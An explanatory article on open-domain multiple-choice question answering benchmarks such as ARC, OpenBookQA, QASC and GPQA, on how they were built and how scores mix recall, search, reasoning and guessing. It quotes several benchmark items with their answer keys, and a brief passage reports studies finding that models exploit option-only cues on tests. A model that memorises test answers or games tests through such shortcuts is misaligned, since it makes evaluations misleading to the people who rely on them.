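# Open-Domain Multiple-Choice Question Answering as a Test of Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning in Language Models

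## What is an open-domain multiple-choice question?

An open-domain multiple-choice question asks a language model to pick the correct answer from a short list, without giving it a passage that contains the answer. A language model is a program that produces text, trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. "Open-domain" means that the necessary information may be anywhere. The model may have absorbed it during training, it may be in a document that somebody would have to search for, or it may not be in any single place, so that the model has to work the answer out. Researchers assemble hundreds or thousands of these questions into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, and report the percentage that a model gets right.

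The format comes from school and professional exams, and so does its vocabulary. Fleming College's *Writing Defensible Multiple-Choice Test Questions*, a guide for teachers, asks for a stem (the question text), one key (the correct option) and three distractors (options that are plausible but wrong). The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, follows the same pattern. It is a set of grade-school science questions that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) presented in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, and the files that the Allen Institute for AI distributes, as AI2 (2018) describes them, have separate fields for the stem, the choices and the answer key. One of its questions reads:

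"Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are (A) luster, (B) mass, (C) weight and (D) hardness.

The key is luster, and the other three options are the distractors. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options, so 25% here and 12.5% on a question with eight. Clark and colleagues included a "guess-all" entry among the systems they tested on ARC, which rated all options equally and earned 1/k of a point on each question. It scored 25.02% rather than exactly 25% because a few ARC questions have three or five options.

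### What the model has to work with

In a closed-book test, the model sees only the stem and the options, so it has to rely on its stored knowledge, which is whatever it can produce from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) describe training as a form of compression that stores recurring regularities from the training text in the weights. In their account, the finished model predicts from both its weights and the text in front of it. They run ARC closed-book as one of several tests of what is in the weights.

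In a retrieval-augmented test, a search system finds documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Researchers can also skip the search and give the model oracle evidence, which is text they already know contains the needed facts. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) treats this as a perfect search, after which the model still has to use and combine the evidence.

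It is not always obvious which facts a question requires. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, introduced OpenBookQA, whose questions come with a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through, and the correct answer is a steel spoon. The book states that metal conducts heat, but a model given only this fact must still know that steel is a metal. Mihaylov and colleagues therefore ran two oracle tests, one with the book fact alone and one that added the second fact as written by the question's author. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, cautions against treating any oracle score as an upper limit on performance, because the selected text may omit neighboring sentences that would have helped.

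### Four routes to "luster"

The most direct way to answer the question is by recall. Geology texts define luster as the way a mineral's surface reflects light, and an introductory text may well add that people judge it by eye. A model that learned such a sentence only has to match it to option A. However, Clark and colleagues printed this question in their paper with the correct answer marked, so a model trained on web text may have memorized the question and the letter of its answer without learning anything about minerals.

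A model with access to a search system can look up the answer, but a simple search did not work for this question. Clark and colleagues had a program pair the stem with each option and search 280 gigabytes of text, mostly from the web, for a matching sentence. The text contained nothing like "a material's luster can be determined by looking at it". A program that counted which words tend to occur together also failed, because "mineral" appears unusually often near "mass" and "hardness". A better search might find a page on identifying minerals that describes metallic, glassy and dull lusters. The model would then have to recognize that these words all describe how a thing looks.

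If instead no stored or retrieved sentence connects luster with looking, the model can still infer the answer from simpler facts. Mass and weight are measured with a scale, hardness is tested by scratching the mineral against something, and luster is a kind of shine, which people see. Clark and colleagues list the question as an example of multihop reasoning, which combines several facts. The structure is easier to see in QASC, a benchmark that Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) built entirely from questions of this type. One stem asks what differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The key, electricity production, follows from the facts that differential heating of air produces wind and that wind is used for producing electricity. Neither the stem nor the key mentions wind, so the model has to supply the connecting idea. It still has to recall or search for the simpler facts.

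A solver can eliminate two of the options with almost no knowledge of geology. In everyday use mass and weight go together, so a method that revealed one would reveal the other, and neither can be the answer because the question has only one correct answer. Guessing at random between the remaining options, luster and hardness, succeeds half the time, twice the 25% expected from guessing among all four.

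A test-taker can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example where the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options may pick the can because it is the only beverage, which Balepur and colleagues count as a shortcut. It may instead infer that the missing question is probably about recycling and choose the can for that reason. This worries them less, because the model has then in effect answered the original question.

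Language models do use cues like these. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that in many benchmarks, most models can beat random guessing from the options alone. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models given the whole question often use the same reasoning strategies as when the stem is missing. So a written chain of reasoning does not prove that a model solved the question the way the examiner intended.

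### Why the score does not reveal the route

A model that recalls the definition of luster and a model that guesses can both answer A and earn one point. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the effect of luck, but the average still combines correct answers reached in different ways.

Some of the mixture yields to arithmetic. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions by David Rein and colleagues, and its hardest part, called GPQA Diamond, has four options per question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model from Google, answered 38.6% of Diamond correctly. Suppose that the model knew the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guessed evenly among the options on the rest. Then

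K + (1 − K)/4 = 0.386,

which gives K ≈ 0.18. The lucky guesses make up about 0.205 of all questions, or 53% of the model's correct answers. Nothing in the model's own output shows which correct answers those were. The supposition is crude, of course. A model that first strikes out two options neither knows the answer nor guesses evenly, and the formula has no place for it.

Luck matters much less at the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, where the testing firm publishes its own measurements, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, and the same formula attributes only a little over 1% of its correct answers to luck. However, a model could reach 96% by any combination of recall, search and inference, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

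Xia gives an example of how search and stored knowledge get confused. Two systems both score 0.60 when they have documents to read. Without the documents, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The first gets most of its score from the documents, while the second could answer most of the same questions without them. Xia's experiments use free-text answers, but the example also applies to multiple-choice questions.

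People who use the same benchmark can disagree about what it tests. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a library of tests that the UK government maintains, lists the benchmark under "Knowledge", while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses its Diamond questions because they demand "deep, multi-step scientific reasoning". Both descriptions are probably right about some of the questions, but an accuracy score doesn't show how many. The main difficulty in interpreting these benchmarks is working out how much of a score comes from knowledge and how much from reasoning. Researchers investigate this by withholding the stem, hiding the options or supplying documents, and measuring how much accuracy changes.

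### Why researchers use the format anyway

The most practical reason for using multiple choice is that a program can instantly check a letter against the key, whereas free text is awkward to grade. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso et al., 2025) points out that the simplest automatic check, a character-by-character comparison, rejects "The answer to this question is A" when the reference answer is "A". *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) explains that its test, MMLU, was designed to be simple to evaluate because generated text was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard metric. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) attributes the popularity of multiple-choice and short-answer tests to their objectivity and the ease of scoring them automatically at scale.

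The known chance level also gives a baseline for interpreting scores. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-3 on MMLU, the versions with up to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights) scored about 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Without that baseline, a reader might have taken 25% as a sign of modest knowledge. The version with 175 billion parameters scored 43.9%. Test designers can lower the chance level by adding distractors. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to MMLU, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, partly to make lucky guesses rarer.

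Aguirre and colleagues attribute the large number of multiple-choice benchmarks to the supply of human exams. ARC draws on state school tests from Massachusetts, New York and elsewhere, though about two thirds of its questions came from a content partner that Clark and colleagues do not name. For MMLU, students gathered freely available questions online, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Human results are sometimes available for such exams. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues report that a test-taker at the 95th percentile gets around 87% on the medical licensing exam.

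Exam questions can be hard to find because most examination boards release only a few practice tests, and Clark and colleagues had to search for several months. Other benchmarks use newly written questions, from crowd workers for OpenBookQA and QASC and from subject experts for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The multiple-choice format is also less realistic, as Aguirre and colleagues note, because people don't normally include a list of possible answers when they ask a chatbot a question.

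### The main benchmarks

The best-known sets run from third-grade science to questions that stump most specialists.

| Benchmark | Year | Subject | Questions | Options per question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2018 | School science, grades 3 to 9 | 7,787 | 3 to 5, usually 4 | Clark and colleagues |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | Elementary science | 5,957 | 4 | Mihaylov and colleagues |
| QASC | 2020 | Elementary and middle-school science | 9,980 | 8 | Khot and colleagues |
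| MMLU | 2020 | 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law | 15,908 | 4 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 14 disciplines | 12,032 | Up to 10 (average 9.47) | Wang and colleagues |
| GPQA | 2024 | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 448 | 4 | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Over a hundred academic subjects | 2,500 | 5 or more, on the 24% that are multiple-choice | Phan and colleagues |

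A published score may cover only part of a question set. Clark and colleagues divided ARC into an Easy Set of 5,197 questions and a Challenge Set of 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. GPQA scores usually refer to the 198 Diamond questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about half a percentage point.

About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, roughly 600, are multiple-choice. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase, and give the model no options to eliminate. The 1/k chance level for questions with k options therefore does not apply to the overall score. Around 14% of all questions also include an image that the model has to interpret.

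## How does it differ from a reading-comprehension question?

A reading-comprehension question comes with a passage that contains the answer, while an open-domain question does not. For example, one of ARC's easier questions asks which property of air a barometer measures, with speed, pressure, humidity and temperature as the options. To turn it into an item like those in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a writer would provide a short paragraph that includes the sentence "Air pressure is measured with a barometer" and ask what a barometer measures. The model would answer by marking a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph, which in this case is "Air pressure".

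Reading-comprehension questions can also be multiple choice. RACE is a set of nearly 98,000 questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students. Each item has a passage, a question, a correct answer and three distractors, as *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes. A RACE version of the barometer item would keep ARC's four options and only add the paragraph above them. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gives exam questions to language models using one prompt for items with a passage and another for items without. The two prompts differ only in the passage and a short instruction to base the answer on it.

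### What the passage does for the reader

*MultiWikiQA* (2025) describes reading comprehension as essentially finding an answer in a document given to the model. This can take more than matching words. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) adapted 800 items from RACE and found that the longest run of words a question shared with its passage averaged 1.8 words. A program that chose the option closest to the passage in word meaning scored 27.3%, about chance. Still, a reader of these items knows that a few paragraphs contain everything needed to answer.

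With an open-domain question, the model has to know the fact already or find a text that states it. Most of what a search engine returns will be useless, so the model also has to judge which sentences matter, and it often has to combine them. Clark and colleagues discuss an ARC question about what prompts an animal's fight-or-flight response. The correct answer is competition for food, but few sentences in their collection of science text connect the two. One sentence lists competition with livestock among the threats to a species, and another says that reptiles go into fight-or-flight mode when they face a threat. The livestock sentence doesn't mention fight or flight, so its relevance only becomes clear alongside the other one.

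The two formats also differ in how much a model should rely on the text it reads rather than its memory. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that a model should follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. That rule suits a reading test, where the passage determines the correct answer. Suppressing stored knowledge can even help on such tests. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained without cues about particular named entities, such as people and places, did better than ordinary models on SQuAD and other tasks that supply the facts. Closed-book tests reward the knowledge that such training suppresses. A model that answers open-domain questions with a search engine can't simply defer to the text, because some of the pages it finds will be irrelevant or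 wrong.

### Giving a reading model a search engine

Clark and colleagues wanted to see how a strong reading model would do on ARC, so they adapted BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), then among the best systems on SQuAD. BiDAF needs a passage to read and answers with a span. ARC has no passages and wants a letter, so the conversion has to bridge both gaps:

1. For each option, a search engine takes the stem plus that option as its query and looks through the ARC Corpus, 14 million science-related sentences mostly from the web.
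2. A program discards sentences that lack the option, contain a negation, run past 300 characters or look garbled. It keeps the eight with the highest search scores across all the options.
3. The program joins these sentences into one paragraph.
4. BiDAF reads the paragraph and the stem and selects a span.
5. The program drops common words such as "the", reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, and picks the option with the largest share of its words inside the span.

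This could work well for the barometer question. If BiDAF marks "air pressure", the span covers all of option B and no part of the others. The last step is crude, though. Another ARC question asks what happens to the mass and weight of a rocket that escapes Earth's gravity. In one option the mass stays the same and the weight changes, and in another it is the reverse. Both contain exactly the same words, so they tie whatever span BiDAF selects.

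BiDAF, a reading model trained on SQuAD and then on science questions, scored 26.54% on the Challenge Set. Guessing scores 25.02%, and the margin of error was 2.5 points either way, so Clark and colleagues had no evidence that BiDAF did better than chance. On the Easy Set it scored 50.11%, about twice chance, but the search engine alone, using the same corpus, scored 62.55%. The comparison favors search somewhat, because one of the two programs that sorted the questions into Easy and Challenge was itself a search program, although it used a different collection of text. Even so, adding the reading model did not improve on plain search.

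The corpus was probably not the main problem, since Clark and colleagues estimated from a sample of Challenge questions that it mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of them. They put much of the blame on the search step, which favors sentences that closely resemble the question over sentences that each match part of it and together explain the answer. But BiDAF's score alone can't show whether the search missed the right sentences or the reader failed to use them.

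### What happened when people chose the sentences

In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the search engine's choices with choices made by people. They mainly aimed to label what answering ARC questions requires. Clark and colleagues had sorted 100 Challenge questions into types, but they gave examples of each type without definitions and did not report whether different people would sort the questions the same way.

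Boratko and colleagues defined seven kinds of knowledge and nine kinds of reasoning. The knowledge labels include "definition", "basic facts" and "causes and processes". Besides "multihop", the reasoning labels include "linguistic matching" (lining up the question with a retrieved sentence) and "question logic" (for questions that make no sense without their options). At least three of the ten annotators labeled each of 192 Challenge questions. Annotators could give a question several labels, in order of importance.

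The annotators agreed fairly well about knowledge. All of them put the same label first on 64 of the 192 questions, and Fleiss' κ was 0.342, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about reasoning, where only 27 questions had a unanimous first label. Annotators used the "multihop" label on 45 questions, but a majority chose it on only six, and it was never unanimous. The paper gives κ for reasoning as −0.683, which must be an error, because κ cannot fall below −0.5 with three or more annotators per question. Even without a valid κ, the low number of unanimous questions is enough to show that the reasoning labels are unreliable.

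Boratko and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have disagreed mainly about the order of the labels. One of their examples points to a deeper difficulty, which is that the need for multihop reasoning is not strictly a property of the question. The example asks how giant redwoods change energy, and the correct answer is that they change solar energy into chemical energy. If the search returns a sentence saying that trees do this, the question needs only linguistic matching. If it returns one sentence saying that plants do this and another saying that trees are plants, the question needs multihop reasoning. In a reading-comprehension test, the passage determines which kind of reasoning is needed, but in an open-domain test it depends on what the model knows or finds.

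For the search test, Boratko and colleagues used the same labeling interface, which let annotators search the ARC Corpus with their own queries, such as "metals are solid at room temperatures", and mark the sentences that helped. They then ran DrQA, an existing reading model, on 47 questions with two sets of text, turning its spans into options by the overlap rule used for BiDAF. DrQA answered 7 questions correctly (15%) with sentences that the search engine found from the question and options, and 27 (57%) with sentences that people had marked as relevant.

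This gain of 42 percentage points, with no change to the reader, is strong evidence that search was the main bottleneck. (The paper at one point calls it a gain of 42 percent, but the number of correct answers nearly quadrupled.) The size of the gain is less certain. With only 47 questions, the 57% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The interface also let annotators check which option was correct, so some of them may have looked for sentences supporting an answer they already knew, which no search engine could do. DrQA still missed 20 questions when given hand-picked text, so better search alone would not have solved ARC.

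Musa, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge*, tried to get some of this gain automatically. They used the same model throughout to judge whether a sentence supports an answer, and varied only the search. With the original question as the query and the eight best sentences pooled across the options, their system scored 25.12% on the Challenge test questions. Keeping the two best sentences for each option, usually also eight in total, raised this to 31.61%. Pooling had apparently left some options with no evidence for the model to judge. Rewriting the queries to keep only the important words, and keeping 30 sentences per option, raised the score to 33.20%. The total gain of 8 points is far short of what human searchers achieved, although the two studies used different reader models and questions.

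### Reading tests that need little reading

A question with a passage tests reading only if the model needs the passage to answer it. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked this by training reading models on altered data. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places. In the passage-only version, they assigned questions to passages at random.

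On some reading-comprehension benchmarks, models keep much of their accuracy when given only the question or only the passage. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of machine-generated stories, a model with only the question scored 91%, against 93% for the best model with both the question and the story. On Who-did-What, which asks for a person's name missing from a news sentence, a model with only the passage scored 52.2%, against 67.0% with both. On SQuAD, by contrast, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question. Kaushik and Lipton attribute this to the span format, which forces the model to use the passage.

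They did not test RACE, but a group at Cambridge University later did. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained models on the question and options alone, using RACE++ (an enlarged version of RACE) and two other benchmarks. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, extended the test to dialogues and speeches, using models trained only on RACE++.

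| Benchmark | Material | Chance level | Without passage | With passage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | English exams for Chinese students | 25% | 57.3% | 85.0% | Liusie and colleagues |
| COSMOSQA | Commonsense questions | 25% | 68.5% | 84.5% | Liusie and colleagues |
| ReClor | Graduate-level logical reasoning | 25% | 51.8% | 69.8% | Liusie and colleagues |
| DREAM | Dialogues from English exams | 33.3% | 46.1% | 86.0% | Raina and colleagues |
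| IBM-Debater | Speeches for or against a motion | 50% | 50.0% | 65.0% | Raina and colleagues |

These results contradict a claim by Shaier and colleagues, who distinguish questions about the world, as in SQuAD, from questions about the passage itself, as in RACE. They say that without the passage, models can answer questions about it only by chance. But a model that scores 57% on RACE++ without the passages is doing better than chance. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader without the passage can't know the answer but can rule out David because it is a man's name.

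Liusie and colleagues measure how far a model has narrowed the field with the effective number of options. If the model gives the options probabilities p₁ to p₄, this number is

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A model with no idea which option is right gives each one 25%, so N is 4. If it rules out one option but can't choose between the other three, N is 3, and if it is certain, N is 1. People also do worse on questions with a high N. Three graduate students who did not see the passages correctly answered 92% of the 100 questions with the lowest N, but only 32% of the 100 with the highest.

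Models can also answer some professional exam questions without reading the text. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports that a model without the passage scored about 50% on Cambridge English exams at all four levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced). With the passage, it scored 90.4% at B1 but only 56.9% at C1. The passage probably helped less at C1 because the model had more trouble reading the harder texts. The C1 questions don't seem easier to guess, since the score without the passage was about the same at every level.

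### The same test on newer models

Removing the passage has since become a routine check, partly because newer models have learned so much of the text that reading benchmarks draw on. In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about 19,000 questions from twelve document-based benchmarks without the documents. It answered 29% of them correctly, including 62% of the multiple-choice questions in NovelQA, which are about full-length novels. Many of these were therefore already open-domain questions for GPT-4o. The study also reports that GPT-4o got every question wrong in two other multiple-choice sets, one of them with 2,725 questions. Random guessing would have got hundreds of those right, so the model probably declined to answer or the check failed.

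Language models still answer few SQuAD questions correctly without the accompanying paragraph. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four openly published OLMo models got between 2.4% and 5.8% of the original SQuAD questions right this way. GPT-4 got 8.7% in tests by Shaier and colleagues, while the models they tested on SciQ, a multiple-choice science set, got about half right without the supporting text. Some of that gap is due to the format, since SciQ allows lucky guesses and SQuAD required an exact match. The OLMo models scored 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, but a model could earn much of that score by replying "unanswerable", because the prompt allowed that reply and the paragraph doesn't answer many of the questions in that version.

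Test builders now try to choose material that no model can have learned. *OKBench* (2025) generates multiple-choice questions from recent news. People answered only 10% of the questions correctly before reading the articles, and models with more than about 3 to 4 billion parameters came close to a perfect score once they had the article. So even small models read well on this kind of question, but they lack the information without the article. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) uses LongHealth, a set of long patient records that are entirely fictional. *LongBench v2* (2024) asks multiple-choice questions about long documents, and most models scored 25% to 30% without the document, which is close to chance.

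Others filter the questions afterwards. *RECON* (2026) gave its 1,604 questions about case files to GPT-5.1 and two other models without the files, and removed those that at least two of the models answered correctly, which left 1,414. The models were told to abstain when unsure, so the filter removes questions whose answers they knew but misses many that they could have answered by elimination. *SpecRead* (2026), a test about hardware specifications, tested the small model Ministral-3B without the specifications, and its accuracy fell to 0% on one type of question and 30% on another. A larger model might remember more of the public specifications, so this result may not hold for the strongest models.

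### Open-domain questions that bring their own text

Some open-domain questions also resemble reading-comprehension questions. OpenBookQA falls between the two types because it comes with a book of science facts. Some ARC questions contain a short story of their own. Musa and colleagues quote one in which Emily makes a cup of tea and stirs it with a spoon, and the spoon becomes warm. The question is how the heat got from the tea to the spoon, and the correct answer is conduction. This looks like a reading-comprehension question with a two-sentence passage, but the passage never mentions conduction, so the model has to supply the science.

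Stories like this cause trouble for a system that searches for matching sentences, because a science text is unlikely to mention Emily and her tea. Musa and colleagues therefore split the longer stems, treating the final sentence as the question and adding the earlier ones to each retrieved sentence as evidence. This raised the score of one version of their system from 32.02% to 36.37% on the 299 questions they used for tuning, but lowered it from 33.20% to 30.56% on the test questions.

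## How were questions written to defeat simple search and word matching?

Searching for matching sentences fails on the question about Emily's tea, but it answers a large share of ordinary school questions, because exam authors write for children, who don't have 280 gigabytes of text to search. Clark and colleagues worried that if simple programs can answer much of an exam, the same methods also account for much of any new system's score, and researchers end up polishing them instead of working on the harder questions. On ARC's Easy and Challenge sets combined, a search program alone answers about 50% of the test questions correctly, and a program that only counts which words occur together answers about 53%.

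The Allen Institute for AI, which built ARC, OpenBookQA and QASC, used such programs as filters in all three. For ARC, two programs sorted existing exam questions into the Easy and Challenge sets. For OpenBookQA and QASC, crowd workers wrote new questions, and programs attempted each draft before it could be included.

### The two programs that sorted ARC

The search solver checks whether some sentence in its text collection states the question and an option together:

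1. It joins the stem and one option into a query and sends this to Elasticsearch, a standard search engine.
2. It takes the top-ranked sentence that shares at least one content word with the stem and at least one with the option.
3. It records the engine's score for that sentence as the option's score.
4. It repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest score.

For the barometer question with the option "pressure", the search finds "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", which matches nearly every important word, so the solver picks the correct answer. The collection has no such sentence for the mineral question, but the solver still has to choose, and it picks a wrong option whose best-matching sentence happens to share more words with the query.

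The word-association solver never looks for a statement. It uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two expressions x and y occur near each other than coincidence would explain:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together within a window of ten words, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose "barometer" occurs in one window in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would share one window in 100 million. If they instead share one in a million, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. Unrelated words have a PMI near zero.

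The solver splits the stem and each option into single words, pairs, triples and pairs with a gap between them. It computes the PMI of every stem piece with every option piece, averages the results, and picks the option with the highest average. "Barometer" and "air" both occur unusually often near "pressure", so the solver gets the barometer question right. It gets the mineral question wrong because "mineral" is strongly linked to "hardness" and "mass". A person would decide by the phrase "just by looking at it", but the words in that phrase are common and have little effect on the average.

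A question went into the Easy Set if either program answered it correctly, even by luck. Two programs guessing at random would both miss a four-option question (3/4)² = 56% of the time, so luck alone would put 44% of even the hardest questions in the Easy Set. "Challenge" refers to difficulty for the programs. The two sets cover the school grades in almost the same proportions, with 41.4% of Challenge questions and 41.2% of Easy ones coming from grade 8 exams, so the filter did not simply pick out material for older students.

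### Why the other programs scored about 25%

Clark and colleagues then tried other systems on the test questions. These are the main ones, apart from the reading model BiDAF, which also scored near chance:

| System | How it chooses | Challenge Set | Easy Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search solver with the ARC Corpus | Best-matching sentence | 20.26% | 62.55% |
| TupleInference | Links the question to facts extracted from retrieved sentences | 23.83% | 60.81% |
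| DecompAttn | Judges whether a retrieved sentence implies the option | 24.34% | 58.27% |
| Guess-all | Rates all options equally | 25.02% | 25.02% |
| TableILP | Reasons over tables of science facts | 26.97% | 36.15% |
| DGEM | Like DecompAttn, but also analyzes the option's structure | 27.11% | 58.97% |

Given a margin of error of 2.5 points, none of these systems did reliably better than guessing on the Challenge Set, and the search solver did reliably worse. Clark and colleagues point out that all of them except TableILP and the guesser start with the same kind of simple search as BiDAF. When that search finds nothing useful, the later steps have nothing to work on. TableILP is limited instead by its tables, which cover little of the subject. This also explains its poor score on the Easy Set.

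Clark and colleagues built the ARC Corpus to give systems enough text to work with. They filled in about 100 query templates on 80 school science topics, sent the queries to a major search engine, split the top documents into sentences, and added some existing science text. They estimated that the corpus has relevant text for 95% of Challenge questions, but they based this on an informal look at a random sample, and "relevant" is a fairly loose standard. One question asks what distinguishes fungi from other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The correct answer is that fungi absorb their nutrients. The corpus has one sentence with this fact, another stating that animals ingest their food, and a third that mentions multicellular fungi, which rules out a wrong answer. A system would have to find these three among 14 million sentences and combine them.

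Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *KG2*, sampled 100 Challenge questions and found that for more than half, even a person could not have worked out the answer from the sentences their system retrieved. This doesn't contradict the 95% estimate, which concerns what the corpus contains. They also searched the entire web instead of the corpus, sending each option to Google and choosing the one with the most hits, and this scored 21.58%. Counting hits is a crude way to use the web, so the result mainly shows that more text doesn't fix a method that matches words.

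### OpenBookQA's writing process

ARC's authors could only sort questions that already existed. Mihaylov and colleagues had people write questions to order, starting from facts in WorldTree, a collection of explanations for school science questions. Its creators had marked 2,287 facts as central to at least one explanation, and Mihaylov and colleagues kept the 1,326 that seemed general enough to apply in many situations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then followed this procedure:

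1. A worker receives a random fact from the book and thinks of a commonly known fact to combine with it. For the steel spoon question, the second fact is that steel is a metal.
2. The worker turns the combination into a question with a key and three distractors.
3. A program checks the form. It rejects negation words such as "not" and "except", and requires options of similar length.
4. A search solver and a word-association solver attempt the question. If either gets it right, or if the top three retrieved sentences are enough to answer it, the worker edits the question and tries again.
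5. Five other workers answer the question, which survives only if at least four get it right.
6. A program shuffles the options, because the workers had made option A the key 69% of the time.

Workers produced 8,140 questions this way. The five-person check removed 2,183, leaving 5,957. The check matters because step 4 favors any question that makes the solvers fail, even if it is confusing or has the wrong answer marked as correct. An in-house expert also screened the 1,000 questions set aside for development and testing.

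Mihaylov and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 92%, mostly from answers they had already collected in step 5. They averaged accuracy over the 2,500 answers to the 500 test questions and subtracted three percentage points to guard against overestimating, which gave 91.7%. They justified the deduction with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that an average of n independent samples is too high by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With n = 2,500 and t = 0.03, this is about 1%.

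The weakness of this estimate is that it reuses the answers that decided which questions were kept. A question that 70% of people can answer passes the four-out-of-five check 53% of the time, and when it does, its five answers are 86% correct on average. The inequality does not correct for this selection. Mihaylov and colleagues knew that reusing the answers was risky, so they also collected five new answers to each of 100 random questions from the training, development and test sets. People scored 88.6%, 90.2% and 91.6%, respectively. The test figure almost exactly matches the estimate, so the three-point deduction seems to have been about enough to cover the bias.

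### What the OpenBookQA oracle experiment found

The existing science systems did badly on OpenBookQA, as the filter would lead one to expect. TupleInference scored 17.9%, PMI 21.2%, TableILP 23.4% and DGEM 24.4%. Small neural networks trained on the benchmark's own questions reached about 50% without any facts, including two that saw only the options. Mihaylov and colleagues then gave a similar network the oracle evidence:

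| Evidence given to the model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (best score) | 50.2% |
| The book fact | 55.8% |
| The book fact and related facts from WordNet, a dictionary database | 56.3% |
| The book fact and related facts from ConceptNet, a commonsense database | 53.7% |
| The book fact and the question author's second fact | 76.9% |

The book fact alone adds less than six points, and facts retrieved automatically from the two databases do not reliably improve the score. The question author's second fact adds 21 points. Mihaylov and colleagues conclude that better retrieval should help a great deal. This is reasonable because the missing fact is usually simple, such as "steel is a metal".

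However, the person who wrote the second fact had also written the key, and the two can be very alike. In one question about the moon's surface, the key says that it contains large cavities caused by explosions. The book fact is that the moon's surface contains many craters, and the second fact defines craters as large cavities caused by explosions. A model given that second fact can answer by matching words, which the filter was supposed to prevent. Some of the 21 points probably come from this. But Mihaylov and colleagues note that many of the second facts were incomplete or only loosely related to the question, which helps explain why the model was still 15 points short of people.

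The writing process also didn't guarantee that answering a question requires the book. In a sample of 100 training questions, 21 did not require the fact they were based on. One worker, given the fact that clouds produce rain, asked what clouds look like on a rainy day, with "gray" as the correct answer.

### QASC's two facts and eight options

In OpenBookQA, it was unclear exactly which extra facts a question needed and whether any searchable text contained them. Khot and colleagues designed QASC so that every question came with two known sentences from a collection of 17 million. A worker received one of 928 seed facts, searched the collection for a fact to combine with it, and wrote a question about the combination. The question could not mention the connecting idea, such as "wind" in the question about differential heating of air.

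A search solver and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then attempted each draft question. At least one of the two had to choose a wrong answer, and the worker earned a bonus if both did. Five other workers checked the questions, and Khot and colleagues dropped any that two or more of these workers answered incorrectly or called unanswerable.

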